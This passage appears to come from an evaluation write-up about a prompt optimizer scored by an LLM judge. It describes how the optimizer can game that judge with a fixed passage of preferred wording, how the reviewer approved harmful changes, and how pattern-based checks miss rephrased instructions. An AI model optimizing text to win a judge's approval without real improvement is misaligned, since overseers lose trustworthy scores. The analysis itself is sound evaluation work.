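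Held-out cases would not have exposed the fixed passage of preferred terms, because the same judge scores them. The passage would probably have raised both scores, and the repeated tests would have confirmed the improvement. Wahi lists the judge's insistence on particular wording as a problem that has no program check. To catch this kind of gain, an operator needs held-out cases that people score, or at least a checker whose verdicts never reach the optimizer. A fault that mislabels cases throughout the data would go undetected by held-out cases in the same way.

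The reviewer is an LLM judge, and it reads text written to win its approval. It approved the six harmful changes mentioned earlier, one of which lowered a test score from 88.9% to 33.3%. When it rejects a draft, the drafting model can try up to three times and retains the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more persuasive to the reviewer. The program checks also have gaps because they match known wordings. For example, the check for instructions that tell an agent to read files would miss one phrased in unfamiliar words.
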